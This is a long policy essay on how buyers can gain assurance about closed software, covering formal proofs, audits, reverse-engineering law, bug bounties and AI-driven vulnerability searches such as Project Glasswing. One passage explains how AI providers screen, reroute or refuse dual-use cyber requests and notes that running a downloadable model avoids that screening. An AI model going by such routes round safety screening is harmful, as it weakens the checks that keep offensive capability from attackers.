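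In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, showed what this makes possible. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Claude proved that 239 of the small test programs that feed in these inputs would exit normally, without a crash or memory error.

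According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only those test programs, only inputs under 64 megabytes, and only a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a much less common type of processor than the x86 chips in most servers. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) announced a proof that covered a complete program on x86.

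Both projects proved properties of compiled code, which matters for closed software because the buyer already has the binary. If the VPN vendor supplied a proof about the hospital's exact file, the hospital or a contractor could run the checker without seeing the source code, and nobody would have to show which source produced the binary. The computer scientist George Necula proposed this in 1997 as "proof-carrying code", but it did not spread because the proofs were too laborious to write.

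A proof's weak point is the choice of what to prove. The Check Point mistake let a stranger open a session without causing a crash, so the flawed gateway would have passed a proof like Anthropic's. Catching the mistake would have required a rule about access, and even then the rule could have missed it. If the rule was that no session opens unless the certificate check reports success, the proof could be valid and the stranger would still get in, because the mistake was in the certificate check itself. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to describing the program and its intended behaviour correctly.

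Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to say which properties were proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He notes that even seL4 turned out to have bugs, and that a proof about a binary still depends on accurate models of the processor and of Linux. He also takes the risk of a faulty proof checker more seriously than Kleppmann, who considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past one. For a hospital, the choice of property is the greater worry, because a vendor could truthfully advertise a proof of something trivial and a purchasing manager would have trouble noticing.

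### Who pays the inspector

Anderson's complaint that vendors shop around for lenient evaluators still applies. Janovsky and colleagues think Common Criteria laboratories have a conflict of interest because vendors pay them. They also note that the laboratories keep their methods and results confidential, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

A certificate from a lenient inspector can be worse than no certificate. Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), studied the privacy seals that websites paid to display. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's rules were too weak to keep them out. The Better Business Bureau, which screened applicants more strictly, did not have this problem. A buyer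 that prefers certified vendors should find out how often the certifier rejects applicants.

Vendor funding doesn't necessarily corrupt an inspection if someone else controls the work. Huawei paid for the Banbury centre, which still severely criticised Huawei's software. GCHQ directed the senior appointments, the NCSC chose the products, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year at the government's expense. The choice of products was most open to pressure. In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose them.

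An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence, though it concerned pollution. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. The experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors were far more truthful and that the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

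Software regulators could copy this by charging every VPN vendor a fee and assigning the auditors themselves. Customers could also pay for an audit directly. If an AI audit cost $40,000, the figure assumed earlier for a search of old code, 200 hospitals with the same VPN could share it for $200 each. Each hospital would be tempted to let the others pay, so a health ministry or a joint purchasing body would probably have to organise the arrangement. The vendor would also have to give the auditor access to the code, and a hospital that has already signed a contract without a right to audit has little power to insist on this.

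## The case for letting buyers and researchers test the product

An inspector can read a vendor's source code only if the vendor hands it over, but an attacker can study the hospital group's VPN with only the binary and without permission. Supporters of open testing argue that the hospital, a contractor or an independent researcher should not need the vendor's permission to take the product apart, look for flaws and report them. Schneier made this argument in *Oracle CSO Rant Against Security Experts*, against a vendor that wanted its customers to stop looking for flaws. He wrote that criminals and governments would still find the flaws and would exploit them without embarrassing the company in public.

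### What testers do

The VPN is the easier product to test. The group's contractor installs GateVPN, the invented product, on a spare machine with no patient data and no connection to the hospital's network. The contractor can then send the program unexpected input and watch for crashes or for connections it should have refused. This requires no decompiling, and it might have exposed Check Point's certificate mistake if the testers had switched on IKEv1. For a closer look, the contractor decompiles the binary, and AI models can now do much of the reading.

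A tester of the payroll service can only send requests and study the replies. The same servers hold other customers' data. A careless test could slow the service down on payday, and one that finds a flaw could reveal another company's salaries. The vendor's staff can't tell a test from an attack unless they know about it in advance. Testers therefore need the vendor's consent, agreed dates and preferably a separate copy of the service with made-up employee records.

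| | VPN appliance | Payroll service |
|---|---|---|
| Whose machine testers use | The hospital's | The vendor's, or its cloud provider's |
| What they can study | The whole binary | Replies to their requests |
| Whom a mistake could hurt | Mainly the testers | The vendor and its other customers |
| Main legal obstacles | Copyright law and the licence | Computer crime law and the terms of service |

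### When a buyer may decompile

Many software licences forbid reverse engineering. A vendor might not sue a hospital that ignores the clause, but it could end the licence or refuse support. Losing access to patches could put the hospital in more danger than the flaw it was looking for.

A second obstacle is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking a technical lock on a copyrighted work, such as encryption that protects the VPN's software. An exemption permits this for good-faith security research on a device that the researcher acquired lawfully or has the owner's permission to test. Researchers must work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make such devices safer. The Librarian of Congress reconsiders the exemption every three years, and the current one runs until October 2027.

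The exemption doesn't override the licence. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a US appeals court enforced a contract's ban on reverse engineering that copyright law alone might have allowed. An American hospital could meet every condition of the exemption and still breach its licence.

European buyers have a stronger position, partly because of a lawsuit involving Selor, the agency that recruits staff for Belgium's federal government. Selor had a licence for a program by Top System and decompiled it after the two couldn't resolve technical problems, according to IP Helpdesk's *Breaking down software and borrowing clothing patterns* (2021). CMS's *Decompilation, defences and copyright* explains that Selor did this to disable a faulty function, and Top System sued.

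In October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may decompile a program when necessary to correct errors that affect its operation. According to the law firm Wiggin, a contract can regulate how the buyer does this but can't ban correcting errors. The ruling interpreted a 1991 directive, and Cuatrecasas' *Decompilation of software for error correction* (2021) notes that the current Software Directive uses the same wording.

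The ruling is less clear on whether the hospital may search for flaws that nobody has found yet. Selor knew that something was wrong, but a hospital that decompiles a seemingly working VPN has no known error to correct. A vendor could argue that a hidden flaw doesn't affect the program's operation because doctors can still log in. The hospital could reply that a VPN that lets intruders in isn't working. The hospital's argument is better, but the Top System judgment doesn't settle the point.

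Even if the hospital wins that argument, it may use the decompiled code only to correct the errors. It could presumably report the flaw to the vendor, since that is the usual way to get a correction. Passing the code to 50 other hospitals would be much riskier. The directive also gives buyers a right to observe, study and test a running program to work out the ideas behind it. No contract can remove that right, so European buyers are in a stronger legal position when their tests don't involve decompiling.

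### Permission to test a live service

Neither the American exemption nor the Top System ruling entitles anyone to probe the payroll vendor's servers. In most countries, entering someone else's computer without authorisation is a crime, even if the intruder means well. The US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, but that policy doesn't stop a vendor from suing. Belgium went further in 2023 and gave researchers legal protection if they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find to the organisation they tested and the national cybersecurity agency.

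Elsewhere, researchers depend mostly on the vendor's safe-harbour policy, a public promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. A typical policy lists the systems researchers may test, forbids disrupting the service or copying customers' data, and gives a contact for reports. The promise binds only the vendor, so if the payroll service runs on another company's cloud, the cloud company's rules apply too.

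A hospital choosing between two payroll services can read each vendor's policy on security testing before it buys. A vendor that threatens researchers will probably hear about fewer of the flaws in its software, though a vendor may invite testing and still be careless.

### Oracle's objection

In August 2015 Mary Ann Davidson, chief security officer of the database company Oracle, published a blog post telling customers to stop reverse engineering its products. Oracle removed the post within hours because, an executive told Jackson (2015), it did "not reflect our beliefs or our relationship with our customers". Gizmodo republished the full text, which is an unusually frank case against outside testing.

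Davidson complained mostly about wasted time. Customers hired consultants, who ran an automated tool and sent Oracle hundreds of pages of results. She wrote that some tools were wrong almost every time, and that a customer without the source code couldn't tell whether another part of the program already blocked the supposed attack. Other reports were duplicates. A well-known researcher had just sent her several flaws, and Oracle had already found all of them. She also thought customers should first install their patches, check their settings and move off unsupported versions. That is good advice for many hospitals, and it would have helped some Check Point customers.

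Her other argument was that customers had signed a licence forbidding reverse engineering, and that good motives didn't excuse breaking it. Oracle wrote to customers who had done it, and to their consultants, and required them to destroy the results. It would still fix a real flaw found this way, but wouldn't credit the finder.

According to Davidson, Oracle found 87 percent of its vulnerabilities itself, researchers found about 3 percent, and customers found the remaining 10 percent or so. She used these figures to argue that outsiders added little. But the figures cover only the flaws that somebody found, and outsiders found roughly one in eight of those even though Oracle banned the most thorough way of looking and offered them no reward.

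AI makes it much easier to send vendors reports of flaws, both good and bad. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a reporter with no coding experience describes finding a real flaw in a WordPress add-on with more than 40,000 active installations. It took him six hours with two free models. He could read the add-on's code, so his success is weak evidence about binaries, but it shows how many people can now look for flaws. Many of them will send in bad reports. The open-source project curl ended its payments for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports.

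False reports are the easier problem to solve. Davidson already required a separate request for each flaw, with a test case proving that an attacker could exploit it. A vendor can run such a test automatically, and it will fail if the flaw isn't real. The best models also raise far fewer false alarms than the tools she described (about one in ten for Claude Mythos Preview on open-source code), although they may do worse on binaries.

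Duplicate reports are harder to prevent than false ones. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same AI model to test GateVPN, and each finds the same 30 flaws. The vendor receives 6,000 correct reports and has to work out that they describe only 30 flaws. Requiring proof doesn't filter out the duplicates, because every report includes it. So although AI has weakened Davidson's complaint about false reports, it has strengthened her complaint about duplicates.

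### Paying for flaws

A bug bounty is a vendor's offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. It usually comes with permission to test, which also solves the legal problem. The vendor pays only for results, whereas it pays employees even in months when they find nothing. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (2018) cites a study suggesting that the bounties for Google's Chrome browser and Mozilla's software found flaws more cheaply than full-time researchers would have.

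Davidson asked why she should spend heavily on the 3 percent of flaws that researchers found when the money could pay for another employee. An employee can also build tools that prevent whole classes of mistakes, which a bounty doesn't do. But researchers found that 3 percent without a bounty, and a bounty is meant to raise the share. Browsers are also a favourable case for bounties, since anyone can get a copy and thousands of skilled people know how they work, whereas few researchers own a hospital VPN appliance.

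Bounties work badly if the people sorting the reports lack skill. The researcher Joshua Rogers describes a client that paid a bounty platform about $30,000 a year. The platform told the client that a report was completely wrong, but recommended a reward anyway to encourage the sender. Rogers also emailed a report of flaws in Next.js, a widely used tool for building websites, and got only a standard reply that security reports weren't accepted by email. This is one researcher's experience, but a hospital's contractor could face the same obstacle.

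The hospital also learns very little from a bounty unless the vendor publishes the results. The vendor's rules may forbid researchers to discuss a flaw even after they have been paid for finding it.

### What large and small buyers can demand

A buyer can avoid many of these legal questions by negotiating a right to test before it signs. JPMorganChase, the largest American bank, should be better placed to do this than almost anyone. Yet in April 2025 its chief information security officer, Patrick Opet (2025), appealed publicly to the software industry in *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. He wrote that suppliers had suffered a number of security incidents over the previous three years, and that the bank had cut off some of them to protect itself. He wanted continuous evidence that security controls were working, instead of the annual compliance checks that suppliers offered.

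Opet mainly criticised software sold as a service, which he said was often the only form on offer. He urged other customers to reject services that connect directly to their internal systems without better protection. His appeal to other customers suggests that even JPMorganChase couldn't change the market alone. He also favoured letting customers host the software themselves. If the payroll vendor agreed to that, the hospital would have a binary to test, but it would also have to install the patches itself.

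Smaller buyers get weaker contract terms. In Jones Walker's *Community and Mid-Size Banks Cybersecurity Survey* (2024), which polled 125 executives at American banks with under $50 billion in assets, 58 percent required a right to audit their suppliers. Half required prompt notice of a data breach, and 23 percent required the supplier to cover claims arising from a breach. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, August 2026) repeats the 58 percent figure, but the survey dates from July 2024, before AI made testing cheap.

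A right to audit is also narrower than a right to test. It may let the bank question staff and read records but not decompile anything. A hospital that wants its contractor to use AI on the VPN's binary should get permission for this written into the contract. It should also ask for permission to process the decompiled code on an AI company's servers, which a confidentiality clause might otherwise forbid.

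### Rules that put the duty on buyers

Financial regulators supervise banks more closely than software companies, so they often hold banks responsible for their suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract with a technology supplier that supports a critical or important function must let the bank, or someone it appoints, inspect and audit the supplier. The largest financial firms must also stage a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years, and the suppliers involved must cooperate.

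DORA improves the banks' bargaining position because they all have to ask for the same clause, so a supplier that refuses it loses much of the EU's financial sector rather than one small bank. However, DORA does not give banks a general right to decompile, and it lists source code reviews among the possible tests only "where feasible".

In July 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) built on DORA by writing to the 110 banks it directly supervises (Euronews, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) gave them until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI models that find and exploit flaws quickly. She wrote that banks remain "fully accountable" for risks from outsourced technology and should find out whether their suppliers are ready to disclose and patch flaws faster. She also recommended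 that contracts require rapid repairs.

New York's Department of Financial Services has put similar pressure on the firms it regulates without giving them comparable rights. In May 2026 it advised them to "validate third-party software code", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). A bank whose software licence forbids decompiling can check that a file comes from the vendor and test how it behaves, but it can't examine how the code works.

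On 11 August, New York's Department of Financial Services sent an alert about a flaw that attackers were exploiting in software for managing other companies' computers. Cooley's *NYDFS Issues Real-Time Alert on Software Exploitation* (2026) explains that firms had to find out immediately whether they or any of their suppliers used the software, check for intruders and confirm that the patch was in place. The alert applied existing rules and came a day after the vendor told its customers about the patch. Pape's *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms* (2026) reports that the department later acknowledged that the flaw had affected some of the firms it regulates.

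A duty on buyers works best when it covers things they control, such as knowing which products they use and installing patches. A small bank can't make a large vendor search its code, even if a regulator says the bank is accountable. Community bank executives have asked for standards that account for the risk from vendors, according to *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026).

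DORA doesn't cover hospitals. The EU's NIS2 directive requires the hospitals it covers to consider each direct supplier's vulnerabilities and security practices, but it doesn't require contracts to include an audit right like DORA's. The hospital group would have to negotiate for that right.

### Who may use the strongest models

Even with the vendor's permission, a hospital may not be able to use the best tools. Large American banks got early access to Anthropic's Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and by May 2026 they were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found. Euro-area banks had no access, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). The ECB supervisor Frank Elderson told them this was "not an excuse for inaction". They still couldn't use some versions of the model in July, when the ECB required them to submit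 AI cyber strategies, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026).

Developers restrict these models because they can't easily tell defenders from attackers. A hospital's contractor and a ransomware gang might upload the same GateVPN binary and ask the same question. One safeguard is a program that screens requests and either refuses the dangerous ones or passes them to a weaker model. OpenAI began rerouting some requests this way in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

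If the contractor doesn't notice that rerouting has switched the work to a weaker model, the hospital may get a clean report from a much less thorough search than it paid for. Refusals cause trouble later, when the vendor wants proof that a flaw is exploitable. A model is more likely to refuse to produce that proof than to refuse to point out a suspicious line of code.

Verified-access programmes try to solve this by checking who is asking. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's models refuse fewer requests from people and companies that prove their identity and do legitimate security work. In April OpenAI also offered vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for tasks such as analysing binaries without the source code. An identity check can keep out anonymous criminals, but it doesn't show that the hospital's licence allows decompiling.

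A specialist testing firm will pass the screening for restricted models more easily than a hospital with two security staff. The hospital could avoid the screening by running a freely downloadable model on its own machines, but these models are usually less capable than the best restricted ones, and attackers can download them too.

### Sharing the cost of a test

Few hospitals could justify testing the VPN on their own. Suppose a year of testing costs $150,000: $30,000 for a laboratory and legal advice, $40,000 for AI searches of four releases, and $80,000 for specialists to confirm the findings and deal with the vendor. That is almost twice the $80,000 a year the hospital might pay for the VPN. If the testing lowers the yearly chance of a $500,000 break-in by one percentage point, it saves the hospital an expected $5,000 a year.

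The same test could protect every hospital that uses GateVPN. Suppose a pool of hospitals pays another $50,000 for someone to manage the work and keep the findings secure. All the figures are invented.

| Hospitals sharing the test | Total cost per year | Cost per hospital | Expected saving per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $5,000 |
| 20 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 40 | $200,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
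| 200 | $200,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The pool breaks even with 40 members. With 200, it spends $200,000 to save an expected $1 million. It also spares the vendor most of the duplicate reports, because it reports each flaw once, whereas 200 separate testers might have sent 6,000 reports in total. However, some variety is lost, since separate testers with different tools might have found different flaws. The pool could spend part of its budget on a second model to offset this.

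As with a shared audit, each hospital would be tempted to let the others pay, since it would get the vendor's patches anyway. So the pool needs to offer its members something extra, such as a record of how quickly each vendor fixes its flaws, to use when choosing their next VPN. It could also tell them which settings to change while they wait for a patch. It shouldn't send them the technical details of a flaw, because one careless member among 200 could leak them.

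When a simulated attack on a shared supplier might harm its other customers, DORA already lets several financial firms agree with the supplier on a single pooled test, which one of the firms directs. The same arrangement would suit the payroll service, whose vendor might accept one test a year on a separate copy but is unlikely to accept 200. Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies and hospitals already exchange warnings about attacks, could organise such tests for its members.

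A pool would also have more bargaining power than a single hospital. 200 hospitals paying $80,000 each bring GateVPN's vendor $16 million a year, which should be enough to get the ban on decompiling removed from their licences. They would need that power again if the vendor left a serious flaw unfixed, and could threaten to buy a different VPN. That would be more credible than threatening to publish the flaw after 90 days, as Google's researchers can, because publishing it would help attackers break into the hospitals' own networks.

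## The case for leaving the search to vendors

Only the vendor can issue a patch for the hospital group's VPN, so anyone who finds a flaw in it has to report it to the vendor. Some people conclude that the vendor should do the searching too, and that governments should mostly stay out of it. GateVPN's vendor has the source code, the history of every change and its own automated tests. When a model flags a suspicious function, an engineer who knows that code may be able to tell within minutes whether an attacker could reach it. A hospital's contractor, working from the binary, might need days to do the same, and would then have to convince the vendor that the flaw is real.

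Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives this view some support. Companies had used Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to companies fixing their own code, while most open-source fixes depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough, because the 2,100 flaws may have included many minor ones.

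The other half of the argument is that legal duties waste effort. If two of a vendor's ten security engineers spend their time documenting procedures for a regulator, only eight are left to look for flaws. The US government has come to accept this argument.

### Signed promises to the US government

In September 2022 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-22-18, which told federal agencies to get a signed attestation from their software vendors. A companion memorandum, M-23-16, followed in 2023. On the standard form, the vendor's chief executive or a deputy confirmed that the company protected the computers on which it built its software, tracked where the software's components came from, ran automated checks for vulnerabilities before every release, and had a policy for fixing what it found.

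The budget office withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026 by issuing M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. In it, the office's director, Vought (2026), called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also complained that it ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements that suited their own needs.

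Agencies can still use the attestation form, and their contracts can require vendors to supply an up-to-date SBOM on request. For a cloud service, the SBOM should describe the software running on the vendor's servers. Each agency must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware, and the agency's head remains responsible for securing both.

"Unproven" is hard to dispute, since a signature doesn't show that a product has fewer flaws, but "burdensome" is more doubtful. The form was only a few pages long, and it asked for the kind of search that vendors should be doing anyway. Withdrawing it could create more paperwork, because suppliers now have to follow each agency's requirements instead of one federal standard, as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* points out. A false signature also exposed a vendor to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act,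 like the one Illumina settled, and a vendor that signs nothing runs less of that risk.

The form's main weakness was that agencies generally took vendors' answers on trust. In January 2025 the Biden administration ordered a change that would have had vendors send evidence to CISA for checking, but the Trump administration cancelled it that June. A private hospital was not part of this federal process, but it can copy the form's promises into its own contract and sue if the vendor breaks them.

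### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA has also tried to persuade vendors through its Secure by Design pledge, which 68 software companies signed in May 2024. The number of signatories later passed 250. Each company promised to work towards seven goals and to show measurable progress within a year. The goals included expanding the use of multi-factor login, reducing default passwords, getting customers to install patches faster and making CVE records more complete. The pledge isn't legally binding, and each company decides how to pursue the goals and measure its progress.

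Some of the reported results are substantial. Amazon's cloud division announced in November 2024 that customers had switched on multi-factor login for more than 750,000 main accounts between April and October. Amazon had begun requiring it for some accounts during that time, so the figure shows what a vendor can do by making the secure choice compulsory. But none of the seven goals requires a company to search its old code, and undiscovered flaws are harder to count than logins.

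Ivanti was among the first to sign the pledge, and in October 2026 attackers took full control of its fully patched VPN appliances. The hospital therefore shouldn't treat a signature as assurance about a particular product, though this doesn't prove that Ivanti broke its promises.

### Who got the model first

Project Glasswing is a much bigger trial of letting vendors search for themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected defenders instead. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free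 use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the new partners, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to such organisations is a sensible way to ration a scarce model, but it favours the largest vendors. A company that sells VPN appliances to 200 hospitals would probably not have qualified.

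No law made these companies search their code, which counts in favour of leaving the search to vendors. But they had unusual reasons to search. The model was free at first, and Anthropic had warned them that attackers would soon have something similar.

### What the partners reported about their own code

By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, and most partners had found hundreds each. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The companies that gave details reported very different things:

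| Partner or tester | What it reported | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, which runs internet services | About 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical | Very little, because the software runs on Cloudflare's servers |
| Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and VPNs | 75 vulnerabilities in its products | The CVEs it published |
| Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser | 271 vulnerabilities fixed in one version | The code, which is public |
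| Oracle, which sells databases | Finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before | Nothing about the rate itself |

Cloudflare ran the model on more than 50 of its code repositories and reported 400 serious bugs. Its staff considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare was judging its own search, but it had little to gain from inventing serious bugs in its own systems.

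Of the four, Palo Alto Networks is the most similar to the hospital's VPN vendor. The company scanned over 130 products, and for the first time AI models found most of the flaws in its monthly security release (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the total of 75 flaws was more than seven times what the company usually finds in a month. The company had also used OpenAI's models, so the results can't all be attributed to Mythos Preview. CIO Dive reported that the company published 26 CVEs that day, compared with about five usually. The counts of 75 flaws and 26 CVEs can both be right, because vendors sometimes group several flaws under one CVE.

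A critic at the blog flyingpenguin disputes how Palo Alto Networks counted. The company said it had left out products from CyberArk, which it had bought, but three of that day's CVEs were for a product that came with CyberArk. The discrepancy is small, but the critic could find it only by reading the published CVEs, and nobody outside Cloudflare could check Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs that way.

Anthropic gave a much larger total in October. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the project had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 had so far been rated high or critical. The figures came from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That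 estimate may be too high, since partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

The hospital can't use a total like this to choose a VPN, because the total doesn't show which vendors searched their products, which versions had the flaws or how many flaws are still open.

Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026) describes how one closed-source vendor searched for flaws. Netskope sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Its team gave Mythos Preview the source code of two Windows drivers, which run with the operating system's highest privileges. The model proposed more than 40 possible memory errors in a few hours. Netskope counted an error as a finding only if the model could get past every check in an attacker's way and crash the driver three times, each time from a fresh start. Nine errors met this standard, including one that an ordinary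 user of the computer could trigger.

The model also found 17 previously unreported bugs in open-source components that the product uses. For these, a second copy of the model had to reproduce each crash without seeing how the first had found it. The method is demanding, and customers can learn more about how careful Netskope is from its description of the method than they would from a certificate. But they still don't learn which versions contained the nine driver flaws.

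### What outsiders found in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic publishes much more about the open-source flaws it reports itself. Since 22 May it has kept a public ledger with an entry for each finding, and a dashboard with the totals. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, checked them in September and again in November.

| | May | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
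| Entries in the ledger | about 1,600 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that less than 1 percent of the findings had the status "fixed" in the September check. The model also seemed to overrate severity. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Maintainers usually record a rating when they publish an advisory, so this comparison may leave out many reports that they thought too trivial to announce.

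By November, Garrity thought the situation had worsened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted nearly 12,000 new findings in two months, but only 15 more marked as fixed. More than 1,600 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Garrity concluded that the project was shifting the checking work onto volunteers.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found the figures correct but VulnCheck's interpretation too harsh. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report, which gives 629 patches instead of VulnCheck's 217. Maintainers also can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087. They have therefore patched about 12 percent of the flaws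 reported, whereas dividing VulnCheck's count by everything the models found gives 0.6 percent. The 12 percent figure is the fairer measure of the maintainers' progress, and it will probably rise, since many of the reports were recent. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and used the article to advertise its products.

Garrity's argument about quality is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of the findings were real, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without such a review, often at the maintainers' request. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a much worse experience. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws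 Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that 19 of the 34 reports examined for curl didn't describe vulnerabilities and six described low-severity ones. VulnCheck adds that the other nine were still awaiting a decision.

A sceptic could make this argument because Anthropic had published enough information. There is no equivalent for closed products. As Cornelißen points out, the ledger leaves out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software. According to Anthropic's October figures, its open-source scanning accounted for only about 4 percent of the verified flaws. If a VPN vendor's model overrates its findings as badly, or if the vendor has fixed only one in eight, the hospital cannot find out.

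### Fixes that vendors don't announce

A vendor that finds its own flaws can fix them without telling anyone. Suppose GateVPN 9.3 closes a serious hole, but the release notes mention only "stability improvements". The hospital installs urgent security patches within three days and routine updates within six weeks. It treats this update as routine and stays exposed for more than five weeks longer than necessary. Its scanner doesn't flag the hole, because it looks for known CVEs and this flaw doesn't have one.

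Attackers can still discover what changed. In another of Netskope's tests, Mythos Preview compared two versions of the company's Windows program without the source code. It picked 12 of roughly 1,700 changed functions as likely security fixes and confirmed four of them by crashing the old version. Someone with an ordinary user account could combine three of those four flaws to take full control of a Windows 11 computer. An unannounced fix may therefore reveal a flaw to a capable attacker while customers remain unaware of it.

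Nobody knows how common such fixes are in closed software. Even in open-source projects, where anyone can read the changes, 10 of the 75 serious flaws that maintainers had patched by May had no public advisory. Anthropic suspects it missed other patches because they had no advisory either. Epoch AI, a research group, counts the CVEs of 21 well-known organisations and cautions that its figures omit flaws that somebody has found but not disclosed.

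Large vendors announce many flaws. Microsoft's July release fixed 570 vulnerabilities, according to *Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Bicer, 2026). The Secure by Design pledge asks companies to publish a CVE for at least every critical or high-impact flaw that customers have to patch, including flaws the company found itself. It asks the same for flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, the EU's CRA will make announcements compulsory for newer products.

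There is a reasonable case for holding back details, since an advisory can point attackers to the flawed code. But a vendor can label an update as an urgent security fix and explain the flaw a few weeks later. The label is enough for the hospital to decide how fast to install the update. The hospital has nothing to install for the payroll service, so silence does less harm there, but it would still want to know if someone had used the flaw to read its employees' salaries.

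### Vendors that can't search, and products nobody maintains

In the first months of Glasswing, an AI company's choice of partners largely determined which vendors could use the strongest models. A buyer therefore could not assume that a vendor was at fault for failing to search its software with those models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes such access as a new source of competitive advantage in the security industry.

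That excuse became weaker in October, when Anthropic replaced its invitations with a verification programme that has three levels of access. Any organisation with a business account can apply for any level. The lowest level is still restrictive. Its safeguards blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 46 tasks in one set of 50 test tasks, while the middle level blocked none. A vendor that only wants to check its own code may need less access than those tasks required, and Anthropic says its generally available models already find many flaws.

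Reading the code isn't the main expense either. Anthropic later priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens, which are short pieces of text. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, reading a million-line program once costs $250. A thorough search needs many readings and test runs, and may cost tens of thousands of dollars. Even so, a small vendor is more likely to run out of engineers to confirm and repair the flaws than money for the model.

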